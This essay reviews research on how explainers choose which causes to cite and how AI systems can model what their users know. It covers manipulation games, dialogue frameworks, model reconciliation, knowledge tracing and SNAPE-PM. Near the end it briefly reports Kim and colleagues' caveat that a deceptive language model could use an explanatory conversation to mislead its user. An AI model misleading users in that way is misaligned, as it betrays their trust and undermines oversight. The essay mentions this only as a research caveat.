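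A cause the listener already knows can still be worth citing. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and wonders whether that is another. He asks Alice privately why Charlie is cross, and she says, "Because you were late." A literal listener would learn nothing from this, but a pragmatic listener would infer that the birthday isn't a problem, since Alice would otherwise have mentioned it. Bob thus learns that his lateness is the only cause, and he avoids an apology that would only have reminded Charlie of the birthday.

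The maxim of quantity also follows from the model. Suppose Bob's roommates Charlie and Dana have both drunk his milk, and he wants to confront whoever did it. Alice should name both of them, unless the effort of giving the longer answer outweighs its benefit to him. But if everyone knows that Dana usually takes the milk and Charlie seldom does, she loses little by naming only Charlie, because Bob will assume that Dana took some too. This resembles the advice to cite the unusual cause, but here the reason is that Bob can supply the usual one himself.

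### The manipulation game

Explainers often don't know what a listener will do with an answer. Harding and colleagues suggest that the explainer should then prepare the listener for a general task, which they call a manipulation game. In this game, the listener, Bob, picks one factor to change. The circumstances are then redrawn at random with their usual probabilities, and Bob scores a point if changing his factor would change whether the house burns.

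Suppose a house has a 20% chance of having a thatched roof and there is an 80% chance of drought. Bob's expected scores are as follows.

| How fires start | Bob changes the roof | Bob changes the drought |
|---|---|---|
| Only thatch matters | 1 | 0 |
| Only drought matters | 0 | 1 |
| A fire needs both | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Either is enough | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The last two rows use the same arithmetic as the colliding balls, with the roof replacing the improbable ball and the drought replacing the probable one. For example, if a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference only during a drought.

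If Bob takes Alice's answer literally, hearing that the roof was a cause leaves him with three equally probable possibilities. Across these, changing the roof would score 0.67 on average and changing the drought 0.33, so he picks the roof. Likewise, he picks the drought if he hears that it was a cause. Alice can therefore get him to pick the better factor by naming it, which is the roof if a fire needs both factors and the drought if either is enough. When a fire needs both, Bob could expect 0.5 with no answer and 0.8 after hearing about the roof, so that answer has a goodness of 0.3.

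This matches people's choices with the colliding balls. Like the effect size model, the game has no rule about unusual causes. Here the preference arises because Alice wants to tell Bob something useful but doesn't know his plans.

The simple manipulation game has the same weakness as the earliest version of the effect size model, which is that it ignores what actually happened. With the three urns, the game always favours the second, because changing that draw makes a difference about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for either of the others. But people favoured the first urn when the third had given a black ball. Harding and colleagues note that one could instead imagine alternatives closer to the actual event, as Quillien and Lucas do.

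### What listeners infer from the cause cited

If speakers choose causes by such a pattern, a listener who knows the pattern can infer things the speaker hasn't said. Kirfel and colleagues give the example of Suzy, who has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate remembers that Suzy is good at one and bad at the other, but not which. When Suzy says she got in because she passed anatomy, the flatmate can guess that anatomy was her weak subject.

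Kirfel and colleagues tested this kind of inference in two experiments. Some participants watched the colliding balls, and others watched an animation about Suzy and Billy, who share an office with a motion detector. In one version the detector goes off only if both come in, and in the other if either does. Their boss tells one of them to come in the next morning and the other to stay away. Both come in, and the detector goes off. The person who disobeyed is the abnormal cause, like the improbable ball in the collision scenario.

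The first experiment had 154 participants, after the researchers excluded about a quarter of recruits, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Participants first chose an explanation themselves. When the outcome needed both causes, 89% cited the abnormal one, compared with 32% when either cause was enough. They then learned that someone named Ben had seen a similar event and cited one of its causes. Participants knew whether the outcome had needed both causes, but not which cause was abnormal. They rated whether Ben had cited the normal or the abnormal cause, from 0 (definitely the normal one) to 100 (definitely the abnormal one). The average rating was 85 when the outcome needed both causes and 41 when either was enough.

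So people inferred something Ben had not said, but much more confidently in one case than in the other. An average of 41 is not far below the midpoint, and about two in five participants in that group still leaned towards the abnormal cause. Kirfel and colleagues suggest that speakers have two aims, to mention what the listener may not expect and to point out what is worth changing. Both aims favour the abnormal cause when the outcome needs both causes, but they conflict when either cause is enough, so the listener can infer less from the explanation.

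In the second experiment, 143 participants knew which cause was abnormal and had to infer whether the outcome needed both causes or either was enough. Their own choices of explanation were much the same as before. When the outcome needed both causes, 87% cited the abnormal one, compared with 33% when either was enough. They then rated which arrangement Ben had seen, from 0 (either was enough) to 100 (the outcome needed both). The average rating was 74 if Ben had cited the abnormal cause and 27 if he had cited the normal one.

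Bayes' theorem gives a standard for comparison. If the two arrangements are equally probable at the start and Ben chooses as the participants did, then an abnormal cause implies that the outcome needed both with probability

0.87 × 0.5 / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) ≈ 73%

which is very close to the average of 74. For a normal cause the same calculation gives about 16%, so participants were more cautious than they needed to be when they answered 27.

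People seem to have interpreted Ben by asking what they would have said in his place. In the second experiment, 80 participants had cited the abnormal cause when the outcome needed both causes and the normal one when either was enough. Their ratings differed by 59 points depending on which cause Ben cited. Another 44 had cited the abnormal cause both times, and their ratings differed by only 31 points. Interpreting a stranger this way is sensible, but it can mislead a listener whose habits differ from the speaker's.

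The experiments made the inference easier than it usually is, because participants chose between two possibilities and knew everything else. A listener who knew neither how the causes worked together nor which was unusual could not infer either from Ben's answer. But Kirfel and colleagues observe that she might not need to. If Ben chose as most people do, he cited the cause that made the bigger difference to the outcome, and she could act on that without knowing why it did.

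They also identify a gap in the argument from communication. If everybody cited the normal cause where people now cite the abnormal one, and vice versa, listeners could infer just as much. The need to be understood explains why speakers should share some pattern, but not why they share this one. The manipulation game offers a reason, because the current pattern is more useful in it than the opposite one.

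### What the speaker has to know

The model assumes that Alice knows how the fire started, what Bob believes and what he may have to decide, and that she wants only to help him. Harding and colleagues say that later versions could drop the assumptions that she is fully informed and fully cooperative, but much of what Bob learns depends on them.

When Alice says that Charlie is cross because Bob was late, and doesn't mention the birthday, her listener concludes that the birthday doesn't matter. If Alice had never heard about the birthday, her answer would be just as true and her listener would draw the same conclusion, but he would have no good reason to. The more a listener infers from what a speaker leaves out, the more he depends on her having known about it.

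She can also be wrong about Bob. If she believes that he is thinking of moving house, she will cite the drought, and if he believes that she knows about his roof, he will conclude that thatch is safe. Citing the drought is the answer with a goodness of −0.35, even though Alice is honest and understands the fire correctly.

People don't always keep track of what others know, even in simple tasks. Keysar and colleagues (2000) recorded people's eye movements as they worked out which objects a speaker meant. Listeners considered objects that only they could see, and had to correct themselves using what they knew about the speaker's view. The researchers argue that this self-centred habit usually works but can lead to systematic errors. They studied listeners rather than explainers, but an explainer with the same habit would leave out causes that are obvious only to her. An AI system that tailors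 its explanations faces the same problem, since it has to estimate what its user knows.

Listeners' assumption that the speaker is cooperative matters too. In an experiment by David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw, people saw a vehicle accident and then read an account of it that took some false details for granted. They later recalled those details as facts when the account came from a neutral bystander, but not when it came from the driver. Listeners can therefore protect themselves against a speaker whose motives they suspect, but are more easily misled by one they trust. The formula for the speaker doesn't require her to tell the truth, either. Alice is truthful in these examples because a false answer would lead Bob to a worse choice.

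Another limitation is that the theory leaves out listeners who lack a concept rather than a fact. Harding and colleagues assume that Bob already has thatch and drought in mind and is unsure only about how they are related. But someone who has never heard of booster seals can't assign a probability to a seal failure. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce something new, so this is a serious omission for a theory of what listeners lack.

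Kitcher and Salmon's complaint about van Fraassen also applies to the reward. Someone who can choose the listener's goals freely can make almost any true cause come out as the best one to cite. Harding and colleagues' account is less exposed to this complaint than van Fraassen's was, because the answer must still cite a real cause and the manipulation game fixes the goal in advance. The game therefore makes predictions that can fail, as it does with the urns. When the goal is specific, such as replacing a roof, the theory is no more reliable than the evidence about what the listener wants.

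The best evidence of what a listener lacks may come from the listener. In the model, the exchange ends after Bob asks one question and Alice answers it. In a real conversation, Bob could mention that his own roof is thatched, or hear about the drought and ask, "So is thatch safe?"

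## The case for working out the explanation together

If Bob hears about the drought and asks whether thatch is safe, he repairs Alice's badly chosen explanation, and she learns what he needed to know. Some researchers conclude that no explainer can settle the right content in advance, because the listener's need becomes clear only during the exchange and may even take shape there. In their view, explainer and listener co-construct an explanation, producing it together turn by turn. Wachsmuth and Alshomary (2022), in *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand*, object that most research on explainable AI looks for one ideal explanation, whereas people build everyday explanations in dialogue.

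### A question about a broken bone

At a children's surgery clinic in Bielefeld, Germany, researchers recorded a doctor explaining an operation on a boy's broken bone to his guardian. The doctor first gives the operation its medical name, a closed reposition, and then describes it in plainer words. While the boy is asleep, the surgeons will pull the bone straight so that the broken ends meet, and fix it with two or perhaps three wires. The guardian says "mhm" now and then, which lets the doctor carry on, and then, with the doctor's permission, asks whether a colleague hadn't already tried that without success. The doctor confirms this and explains that the bone is in a slightly better position than before, but it won't improve any further, and there is a great danger that it will shift again.

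The doctor began by explaining what the surgeons would do. By the end, the doctor and the guardian had together explained why the boy needed an operation even though somebody had already tried to set the bone. The guardian supplied the foil and one of the facts.

The boy's records presumably mentioned the first attempt, so the doctor might have foreseen the question and chosen the right content beforehand. Still, the exchange shows how easily a listener can correct the choice.

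### Monitoring and scaffolding

In 2021 the psycholinguist Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues developed this view into a framework for explainable AI. They criticize designers for treating the explainee as a passive receiver, or for tailoring an explanation to her only once, from a profile of her expertise and preferences. In their example, a deep-learning system recommends a very unusual combination of further training to a person looking for work. She may want the reasons so that she can dispute the advice, or help with the next step. If the system tells her something about jobs in health services, she may have questions she could not have asked before. A designer could not tell from a profile drawn up in advance which of these explanations she needs.

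The framework keeps track of three things, each of which can change during the conversation:

- C(t), what the explainee understands at time *t*
- M(t), the explainer's estimate of C(t)
- G(t), what the explainer wants her to understand

The explainer can't observe C(t), so he infers it from the listener's questions, nods and puzzled looks. Rohlfing and colleagues call this monitoring. He then compares M(t) with G(t) and adjusts his help to close the gap, which they call scaffolding. The term comes from studies of adults helping children with a task. The adult gives the child enough support to do slightly more than she could alone, and withdraws it as she improves. In an explanation the help can go both ways, as when the guardian told the doctor what was still missing.

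G(t) can differ in kind as well as in amount. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) argues that the form of understanding to aim for depends on the explainer's goal and the situation. Someone may want to know how a device works, or only how to use it, and may move from one to the other as she learns more.

There is good evidence that monitoring matters when people work together. Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych studied pairs in which one person told the other how to build a Lego model. Pairs who couldn't monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. But misunderstandings can be harder to spot in an explanation than in a Lego model, because a listener who has misunderstood a cause may look content. Rohlfing and colleagues leave open which signals show that someone has understood, and how an explainer should measure the distance between M(t) and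 G(t). Until someone answers those questions, designers can use the framework to decide what to track, but it makes few testable predictions.

### Walton's three stages

The philosopher Douglas Walton offered more definite rules in *A new dialectical theory of explanation* (2004), which defines a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding from one party in a dialogue to another. In one of his examples, a newcomer to an office asks a colleague how to make double-sided copies from single-sided originals. He knows roughly how photocopiers work, but not how this one differs from others. To help him, the colleague has to understand both the machine and what he doesn't understand about it.

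Walton later divided such a dialogue into three stages. In the opening stage, the listener asks about something that both parties accept as true. In the explanation stage, the explainer attempts an explanation, and the listener either accepts it or asks about the parts he finds unclear. In the closing stage, they have to decide whether the listener has understood.

Walton warns that people can feel confident they have understood something when they have not, so a listener who says he understands may be wrong. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that repeating what one has heard is also a poor test, and that someone who understands should be able to answer new questions. Walton therefore lets the explainer examine the listener. The colleague could ask the newcomer how he would copy a double-sided original onto single-sided pages, and go back to explaining if he doesn't know. Either of them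 may also stop for practical reasons, since otherwise the conversation could go on indefinitely if the listener never understood.

Ordinary explanations often end without any such test. Cerisier, Remond and colleagues (2026), in *Rapport du Projet de Recherche TRAIMA*, draw on more than a hundred explanations from about 30 hours of French lessons, and describe classroom explanations as having an opening, a core and a closing. In one that lasts 27 seconds, a teacher asks what *il portait beau* means, an old-fashioned way of saying that a man had a fine bearing. A pupil suggests that he carries it well. The teacher repeats this, adds that the man's beauty is natural, and asks whether that is right. A pupil says yes, and the teacher moves on. The pupil may have understood the phrase, or may only have picked up which answer the teacher wanted. Asking the class to use the phrase about somebody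 else would have helped the teacher find out which.

Rohlfing and colleagues point out that listeners come under pressure at some point to show that they have understood. They suggest that the pressure may be weaker with a machine, and cite a study in which students asked a robot more questions than they asked a human teacher.

Arioua and Croitoru (2015), in *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, turned Walton's rules into a formal system that a program could follow. It keeps a list of everything that the listener has asked about and not yet understood. Suppose the newcomer asks why the copier has jammed:

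1. The jam goes on the list. His colleague says that the paper was damp and that damp paper causes jams.
2. He doesn't see why damp paper causes jams, so he asks, and that goes on the list as well.
3. She says that damp sheets stick together. He says he understands, and the second item comes off.
4. He says that he now understands the jam, and the list is empty.

At the third step she can't answer by citing the jam, because it is still on the list. This rule prevents circular explanations. Either party can also return to an earlier point. The dialogue counts as a success when the list is empty, although Arioua and Croitoru acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee real understanding. Their rules also forbid a listener to take back a claim to have understood. They chose this for simplicity, but it excludes listeners who realise later that they didn't understand.

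### Listeners who doubt the explanation

Listeners may doubt a claim as well as wonder why it is true. Antaki and Leudar (1992), in *Explaining in conversation*, found that most of the remarks that looked like statements of causes in the conversation they analysed were backing for the speakers' claims. For example, "The water is hot because the central heating is on" may explain the heat to someone who has just felt the water, but to someone who doubts that the water is hot, it gives a reason to believe it. Antaki and Leudar studied only one conversation, so the proportion may differ elsewhere, but the two uses are easy to recognise.

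A why-question is ambiguous in the same way. *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (Bex and Walton, 2011) gives an example in which Allen says that a town should preserve its old warehouses because they are architecturally valuable, and Beth asks, "Why are they so valuable?" She may accept that they are valuable and want to understand why, or she may doubt it and want evidence. If she doubts it and Allen answers as though she accepts it, he does not resolve her doubt.

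Bex and Walton give the two requests separate rules. A listener may ask for an explanation only of something that both parties accept, and may challenge only a claim that she doesn't accept herself. After a challenge, the speaker has to argue for the claim or withdraw it. In their system, examination tests the explanation rather than the listener, who can check the explainer's account for gaps and contradictions.

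Working out the explanation together lets the listener dispute it, which the conversational models of Hilton and of Harding and colleagues largely leave out. Those models assume that the speaker knows the truth and wants to help, and a listener who only asks for more detail still relies on that assumption. A job-seeker who can dispute a system's reasons for recommending a course may discover that it has misread her qualifications, whereas a clearer account of the same reasons might only have persuaded her to accept the recommendation.

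### How people explain when someone observes them

The Bielefeld researchers recorded 11 consultations, which averaged 9.5 minutes and involved eight doctors and 13 guardians. They divided the discussion of surgery into monologues, where one person held the floor, and dialogues, where people took turns. Monologues, usually by the doctor, took up 73.5% of the time on average. They alternated with dialogues, and the opening monologue was the longest in only three consultations. Guardians started most of the dialogues, though in 10 of the 11 consultations the doctor started at least one. The participants discussed procedures and causes in both monologues and dialogues, so the dialogues did more than clear up details at the end.

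Someone who doubts that people work out explanations together could describe the same recordings as lectures with interruptions. The researchers did not measure what the guardians understood, and all the consultations came from one hospital, where doctors may have followed an established routine for obtaining consent.

Studies of people explaining board games also find that they follow a plan but adjust it to the listener. Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026) summarise their earlier observations in *Bridging the Dual Nature*. Explainers began with the pieces and rules, and brought in strategy and purpose as they went on. In a second study, explainers noticed whether a listener was more interested in how the game was built or in what it was for, and shifted their emphasis to match, though they still spent most of the explanation on how it was built. Some listeners in that study were student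 assistants who worked with the researchers, so their interests may have been easier to notice than a stranger's.

The case for co-construction is stronger when nobody involved is an expert. Naomi Miyake studied pairs of people trying to understand a sewing machine. As Terfloth and colleagues describe her results, the pairs reached a deep understanding by alternating between identifying what a part did and questioning how it did it. Neither person could have planned that explanation for the other, because neither knew it at the start.

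Even tutors, who know the subject and spend the whole session with one pupil, can misjudge what the pupil believes. In 2004 Michelene Chi and colleagues studied tutors teaching pupils about the human circulatory system. The tutors could assess how much of the correct account a pupil had grasped, but they were poor at recognising the mistaken account the pupil held instead. A tutor who doesn't recognise the mistaken account may keep supplying missing facts, which the pupil then fits into it.

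Tutors seem to explain better when they know what the learner already understands. Terfloth and colleagues report a finding by Matthias Nückles and colleagues that tutors with accurate information about learners' prior knowledge made targeted adjustments and communicated more effectively. Jörg Wittwer and colleagues likewise found that explanations adapted to a learner's current understanding worked better than uniform ones. Nückles's finding is a difficulty for the view that a listener's need can emerge only in conversation, because somebody gave his tutors the information they benefited from. Chi's tutors also talked with their pupils and still missed much of what the pupils believed.

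### When a question is worth asking

Dialogue also takes time, and the model of Harding and colleagues offers a way to weigh that cost. When Bob was deciding whether to replace his thatched roof, citing the burned house's roof had a goodness of +0.11 and citing the drought −0.35. Suppose that the figures are the same in reverse if he is deciding whether to move away from the drought, and that he assumes Alice knows which decision he faces. If *p* is her probability of guessing correctly, a guess is worth

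0.11*p* − 0.35(1 − *p*)

If she is 50% sure, a guess is worth −0.12, so she would do better to say nothing. A guess beats silence only when she is more than about 76% sure. If she asks him first, she is certain to get the 0.11, minus whatever she loses by asking. When she is 90% sure, a guess is worth about 0.06, so asking is worthwhile only if she loses less than about 0.05 by it. Asking is therefore most useful when the explainer knows little about her listener, and a doctor who has read the file can reasonably talk for longer before stopping to ask.

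The calculation assumes that the listener can answer. Walton quotes the computer scientist Alison Cawsey, who observed that people sometimes know they haven't followed an explanation but can't say why, and respond only with a baffled look or a "huh?" Her explanation program, EDGE, gave users a "what?" button for this, and then had to guess what had gone wrong. Walton accepts that an explanation may fail altogether if the two people share too little knowledge for one to recognize what the other doesn't understand. The listeners who most need help may therefore be the least able to guide the explanation.

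On one reading, co-construction is compatible with the view that explainers should supply what the listener lacks. It adds a way to find out what that is, because after each reply the explainer has a better idea of what the listener knows and wants, and can choose again what to explain. Most of the evidence fits this reading. For example, the guardian's question revealed something the guardian already knew and the doctor had not mentioned.

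Rohlfing and colleagues make the stronger claim that explainer and explainee work out together what needs explaining. This conflicts with models in which the listener starts with a fixed set of possibilities and a decision to make. The job-seeker who had never considered health services could not have reported a gap in her knowledge of them, and she had no probabilities to update. Her question arose when somebody told her about the work. But the system had to choose what to tell her first without knowing what she would ask. The guardian, too, needed to hear about the pulling and the wires before recognising the operation as the one that had already failed.

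## What an AI system must know about its user, and how it can find out

The views that start from the listener help only an explainer who can estimate what the listener is asking, what he already knows and what he wants to do. The job-seeker's system had to tell her something before it could know what she would ask, and Alice had to guess whether Bob was thinking about his roof or about moving house. Human tutors estimate these things imperfectly even after a whole session with one pupil. An AI system usually can't see whether its user looks puzzled, and it may have only just started talking to them.

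Whichever view its designer holds, an adaptive system needs five things:

1. A faithful inventory of causes, which records what really produced the output.
2. The question and its foil.
3. A user model, which is a running estimate of what the user knows, wants and has understood.
4. A selection rule for choosing causes from the inventory, such as "cite the unusual cause" or the expected reward in Harding and colleagues' model.
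5. A check on understanding, so that the system can correct its estimate and try again.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (*In Terms of Explainability*, 2026) reach a similar list from software engineering. They compared existing definitions and drew out nine requirements, which include models of the user, the system and the context. They also propose that something should count as an explanation only if it is provably correct and measurably helps someone understand. That is a sensible target for a traffic-control system, but few everyday explanations would meet it.

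### The causes and the question

A language model that explains another program's output can invent a plausible story, such as one that cites objects that aren't in the picture. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2024), in *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG*, guard against this by computing the causes separately. In their example, a program labels a street scene a parking lot, with a probability of 52%. Their method removes one kind of object at a time and records the new probability. Without the cars it falls to 17%, without the buildings it falls to 42%, and without the driveways it rises to 76%. A language model then answers the user's questions from a table of these figures and the equivalent ones for other labels, such as "industrial area".

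This ties the answers to measured causes, but a summary of the measurements can still hide one. The table also gives each kind of object an importance score, which is 10 for the cars and 0 for the driveways. Yet removing the driveways changed the probability by 24 points, more than removing anything else except the cars. A user who asks why the program was only 52% sure should hear about the driveways, but a system that selected causes by score would leave them out.

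*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) addresses the question and foil. It describes a program that draws up shifts for hospital nurses under rules that carry penalties. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3 points, and understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus one for each missing nurse. When a user asks about an assignment, the program works out what would have happened without it and checks for new penalties. If someone asks why Zelda, a nurse who prefers day shifts, is working days on a particular Monday, the program can answer that another shift would have gone against her preference. The user chooses the question, but the foil is simply that the assignment did not happen. Explaining why Zelda got the day shift rather than Howard would require a different comparison.

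### Early user models

Early expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists, had little need for a user model. Their explanations mainly helped expert users debug the systems, according to *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018).

Tutoring programs had more reason to model the user. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) credits John Seely Brown and Richard Burton's BUGGY with pioneering the diagnosis of pupils' arithmetic errors by computer. BUGGY treated a wrong answer as the result of a faulty procedure. For instance, a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will work out 52 − 17 as 45 and make the same kind of mistake in other sums. A tutor who knows this can correct the procedure instead of the sum. Programs of this kind relied on handwritten rules,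 so they could recognise only the mistakes their designers had thought of.

### Correcting the user's picture of a plan

A planning program has a model of its task, which contains the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions, effects and cost of each action. It searches for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. The user has her own model of the task, and if another plan has a lower cost in it, she will wonder why the program chose the plan it did.

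Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in the original *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of true corrections to the user's model. The explanation is complete if, in her corrected model,

cost of the program's plan = cost of the cheapest plan

In model reconciliation, a program explains its plan by correcting the user's model of the task. The foil is the plan she expected, and her question is answered once that plan no longer looks better than the program's. The program searches for the smallest set of corrections that achieves this, to avoid burdening her.

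Their example is Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves, and puts the block down. The user expects three steps, because she doesn't know three things about the robot:

- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

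Fetch only needs to tell her that its arm must be tucked before it can move. She can then see that no three-step plan will work and that no working plan is shorter than the robot's.

The other facts are also true, but on their own they would not help her make sense of the plan. If Fetch told her only that moving requires a lowered torso, its plan would look worse than before, since as far as she knows it never lowers its torso. Even if Fetch had told her about the arm, the plan could look wrong again if she later learned about the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever else she learns about the robot's model. Here it requires two corrections, for example that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

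An AI system cannot always choose an explanation by counting corrections. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations can tie for the fewest corrections, and that users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

In a 2018 study, Chakraborti and colleagues asked students to play a robot in a damaged building and explain its routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Each student explained 12 plans by marking changes on the teammate's map. Twelve of the 22 students only had to show that the plan was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other 10 also had to use as little information as they could, and mostly gave the smallest sufficient correction. This is modest support for the method, because the second group's instructions came close to describing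 it.

The students could also see the teammate's map beside their own, but an AI system can't look at its user's beliefs that way. The 2017 paper assumes that the program already has the user's model, though it acknowledges that in practice the program would have to learn this model. The paper also assumes that the user can work out the best plan as well as the program can. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) considers a known user model unrealistic for robots that help people at home, because nobody wants to spell out everything they believe. A robot could instead give corrections that would work for every model its user might plausibly have, but then it would tell many users things they already knew.

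### Updating from a nod and an answer

The alternative is to estimate the user's knowledge from what she does. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of tutoring with large language models (LLMs), traces one method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, to Albert Corbett and John Anderson, who described it in 1994. The method estimates the probability that a pupil has mastered each skill and updates it after each answer.

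An invented example shows the arithmetic. A system starts with a 50% probability that its user knows a certain fact. It mentions the fact, and she nods. Suppose that 90% of users who know the fact would nod, and so would 40% of those who don't. Then

P(knows | nod) = 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 69%

The system now asks a question that tests the fact. Users who know it answer correctly 90% of the time, and the others guess correctly 20% of the time. She gets it right, so the probability becomes

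0.69 × 0.9 / (0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.2) ≈ 91%

Among 1,000 such users, 650 would nod, including 200 who didn't know the fact. Of those 200, 160 would answer the question wrong. A wrong answer would lower the estimated probability that a user who nodded knows the fact from 69% to 22%, which should change what the system says next.

A second nod would raise the estimate from 69% to about 84% if it were independent of the first. The true figure is lower, because somebody who nodded out of politeness will probably do so again. The calculation also depends on the assumed nodding rates of 90% and 40%, which differ from person to person and which a designer would have to measure.

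*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) describes a design that acts on such estimates. If a pupil has probably not mastered a skill, the language model prompts her to explain how she got her answer. If she seems to have several misconceptions, it shows her a worked example and guides her closely through a similar problem. If her mastery is moderate, it gives a hint. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* argues that the test of a learner model is whether it changes what the tutor does.

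An AI system also needs to check carefully whether its user has understood. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested five small language models as mathematics tutors in more than 5,000 dialogues. Another language model judged 81% of the dialogues successful, but the student could solve a fresh problem afterwards in 42%. The tutors were much smaller than today's best models, but the gap concerns how to measure success, and a stronger tutor would still need to test the student with a fresh problem.

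### SNAPE-PM

Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp (2025), in *SNAPE-PM*, describe a program that updates its user model throughout an explanation. It teaches Quarto, a board game in which your opponent chooses the piece you must place. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The program says one or two things about the game.
2. The user clicks a smiley to show that she has or hasn't understood, types a question, or does nothing.
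3. The program updates its estimate of how well she understands that part of the game, and its estimates of four features of the user.
4. It sets up a new decision problem based on those estimates.
5. It searches for the best next move and makes it.

The four features are the user's expertise in games, her cognitive load (how much of her working memory the task takes up), her attentiveness and her cooperativeness. The program tracks them with a dynamic Bayesian network, in which each feature also depends on its own earlier value. The program raises its estimate of her expertise when she gives frequent positive feedback, of her attentiveness when she gives feedback of any kind, and of her cooperativeness when she types questions. It raises its estimate of her cognitive load when she types more slowly and deletes more than she usually does.

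The program decides using a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each state, and the reward for each action. The process is non-stationary, meaning that its probabilities and rewards change during the conversation as the program's estimates of the user change. The program can introduce a fact, explain further one that the user hasn't grasped, or answer a question, and it can do each in several ways.

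For example, it can introduce a rule as a plain statement or by comparing Quarto with a game such as chess. If *e* is her estimated expertise, from 0 to 1, and *c* is the complexity of the rule, from 1 to 3, the program predicts that her understanding will be

- after a plain statement: 0.5 × (1 + 0.5*e* / *c*)
- after a comparison: 0.5 × (1 + *e*² / *c*)

For a simple rule and a user with an expertise of 0.3, the program scores the plain statement 0.575 and the comparison with another game 0.545. At an expertise of 0.8, the scores are 0.70 and 0.82. The program switches to preferring the comparison at an expertise of 0.5, so it favours comparisons for people who probably know the other game.

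Attentiveness matters when a rule needs further explanation. If a user's attentiveness is 0.5, the program estimates that a repetition has a 75% chance of getting through to her and an example a 50% chance. Her cognitive load determines how much the program introduces at once, which is up to twice as much at a load of 0.2 as at 0.6.

Robrecht and colleagues tested SNAPE-PM on five simulated users, named after Harry Potter characters, running 140 conversations with each. "Hermione" responded to 90% of the program's turns, and 90% of her responses were positive. "Neville" responded to 80%, and 70% of his responses were negative. Conversations averaged 135 cycles with Hermione and 482 with Neville. The program mostly gave Hermione new information, but spent more of its turns with Neville deepening what it had already said. A fifth user, "Luna", changed her behaviour every 30 turns. The program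 quickly lowered its estimate of her expertise when her feedback turned negative, but was slow to raise it again while she gave little feedback.

The tests show that the program adapts to feedback as its designers intended. They can't show that its estimates of what users know are accurate, because the simulated users were only sets of probabilities for clicking and typing and had no knowledge of Quarto. Robrecht and colleagues call the use of simulated users a severe limitation, and point out that people give machines less feedback than they give human explainers. In earlier small studies, listeners asked questions or made comments after up to 60% of a human explainer's turns, but after at most 10% of a program's. The simulated users Hermione and Neville did so after 40%.

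The link between feedback and expertise comes from an earlier experiment with people, in which users who considered themselves more expert gave more positive feedback. Negative feedback had no connection with expertise. But this program will treat a polite novice who keeps clicking the happy smiley as an expert, so it will compare Quarto with games she has never played and end the explanation early.

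### Language models that model their users

A language model can start modelling its user without a Bayesian network, because everything she has typed stays in the conversation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this to help people understand the language model itself. In agentic interpretability, the language model explains itself over several turns of conversation, whereas most interpretability research looks for mechanisms inside the model. It takes the initiative, and it builds and uses a mental model of the user to help her form a better mental model of it. Its mental model of her may be implicit, as when it takes account of her remark that she has never heard of gravitational waves, or explicit, such as an organised record of what she has and hasn't understood.

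Kim and colleagues argue that a model with no information about its user would have to either guess what she needed or tell her everything. If she knew no string theory and wanted only enough for casual conversation, she would have to keep reminding the model of both. They imagine a talking version of AlphaZero, whose chess concepts researchers have already taught to grandmasters. It might infer that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and give him puzzles slightly too hard for him to solve alone.

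They also suggest a good way to check understanding. After the conversation, the user predicts how the model will respond to new inputs, and researchers count how often she is right. Explaining through conversation is still hard to evaluate, because each user's replies shape the explanation and no two users receive the same one. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models to stand in for users during development, though SNAPE-PM's tests illustrate how little researchers can establish with simulated users.

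Kim and colleagues suggest that the model can write a summary at the end of the conversation, so that the user can check it and other people have something to inspect and dispute. They have a weaker answer to the problem that language models often don't know why they behave as they do. Such a model may understand its user well and still have no accurate list of causes to choose from. They hope that the user and model can discover the causes together by trying out hypothetical cases. They also accept that a deceptive model could use the conversation to mislead, and they recommend inspecting its internals directly when safety is at stake. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

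### How well language models estimate what people know

Agentic interpretability works only if a language model can tell what its user knows. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) gave seven models a company's Slack messages. The models listed the technical terms connected with each employee and judged whether the employee knew them. Then 27 of the employees rated their own knowledge of the terms from 0 to 100. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, differed from these ratings by 21 points on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 28, and GPT-5 by 33.

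For comparison, if the employees' ratings were spread evenly over the scale, a program that always guessed 50 would be off by 25 points on average. The models were less accurate for people who had written very few messages, but beyond that, having more messages did not improve accuracy. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that much office chat contains little evidence of expertise, and that people know things they never mention at work.

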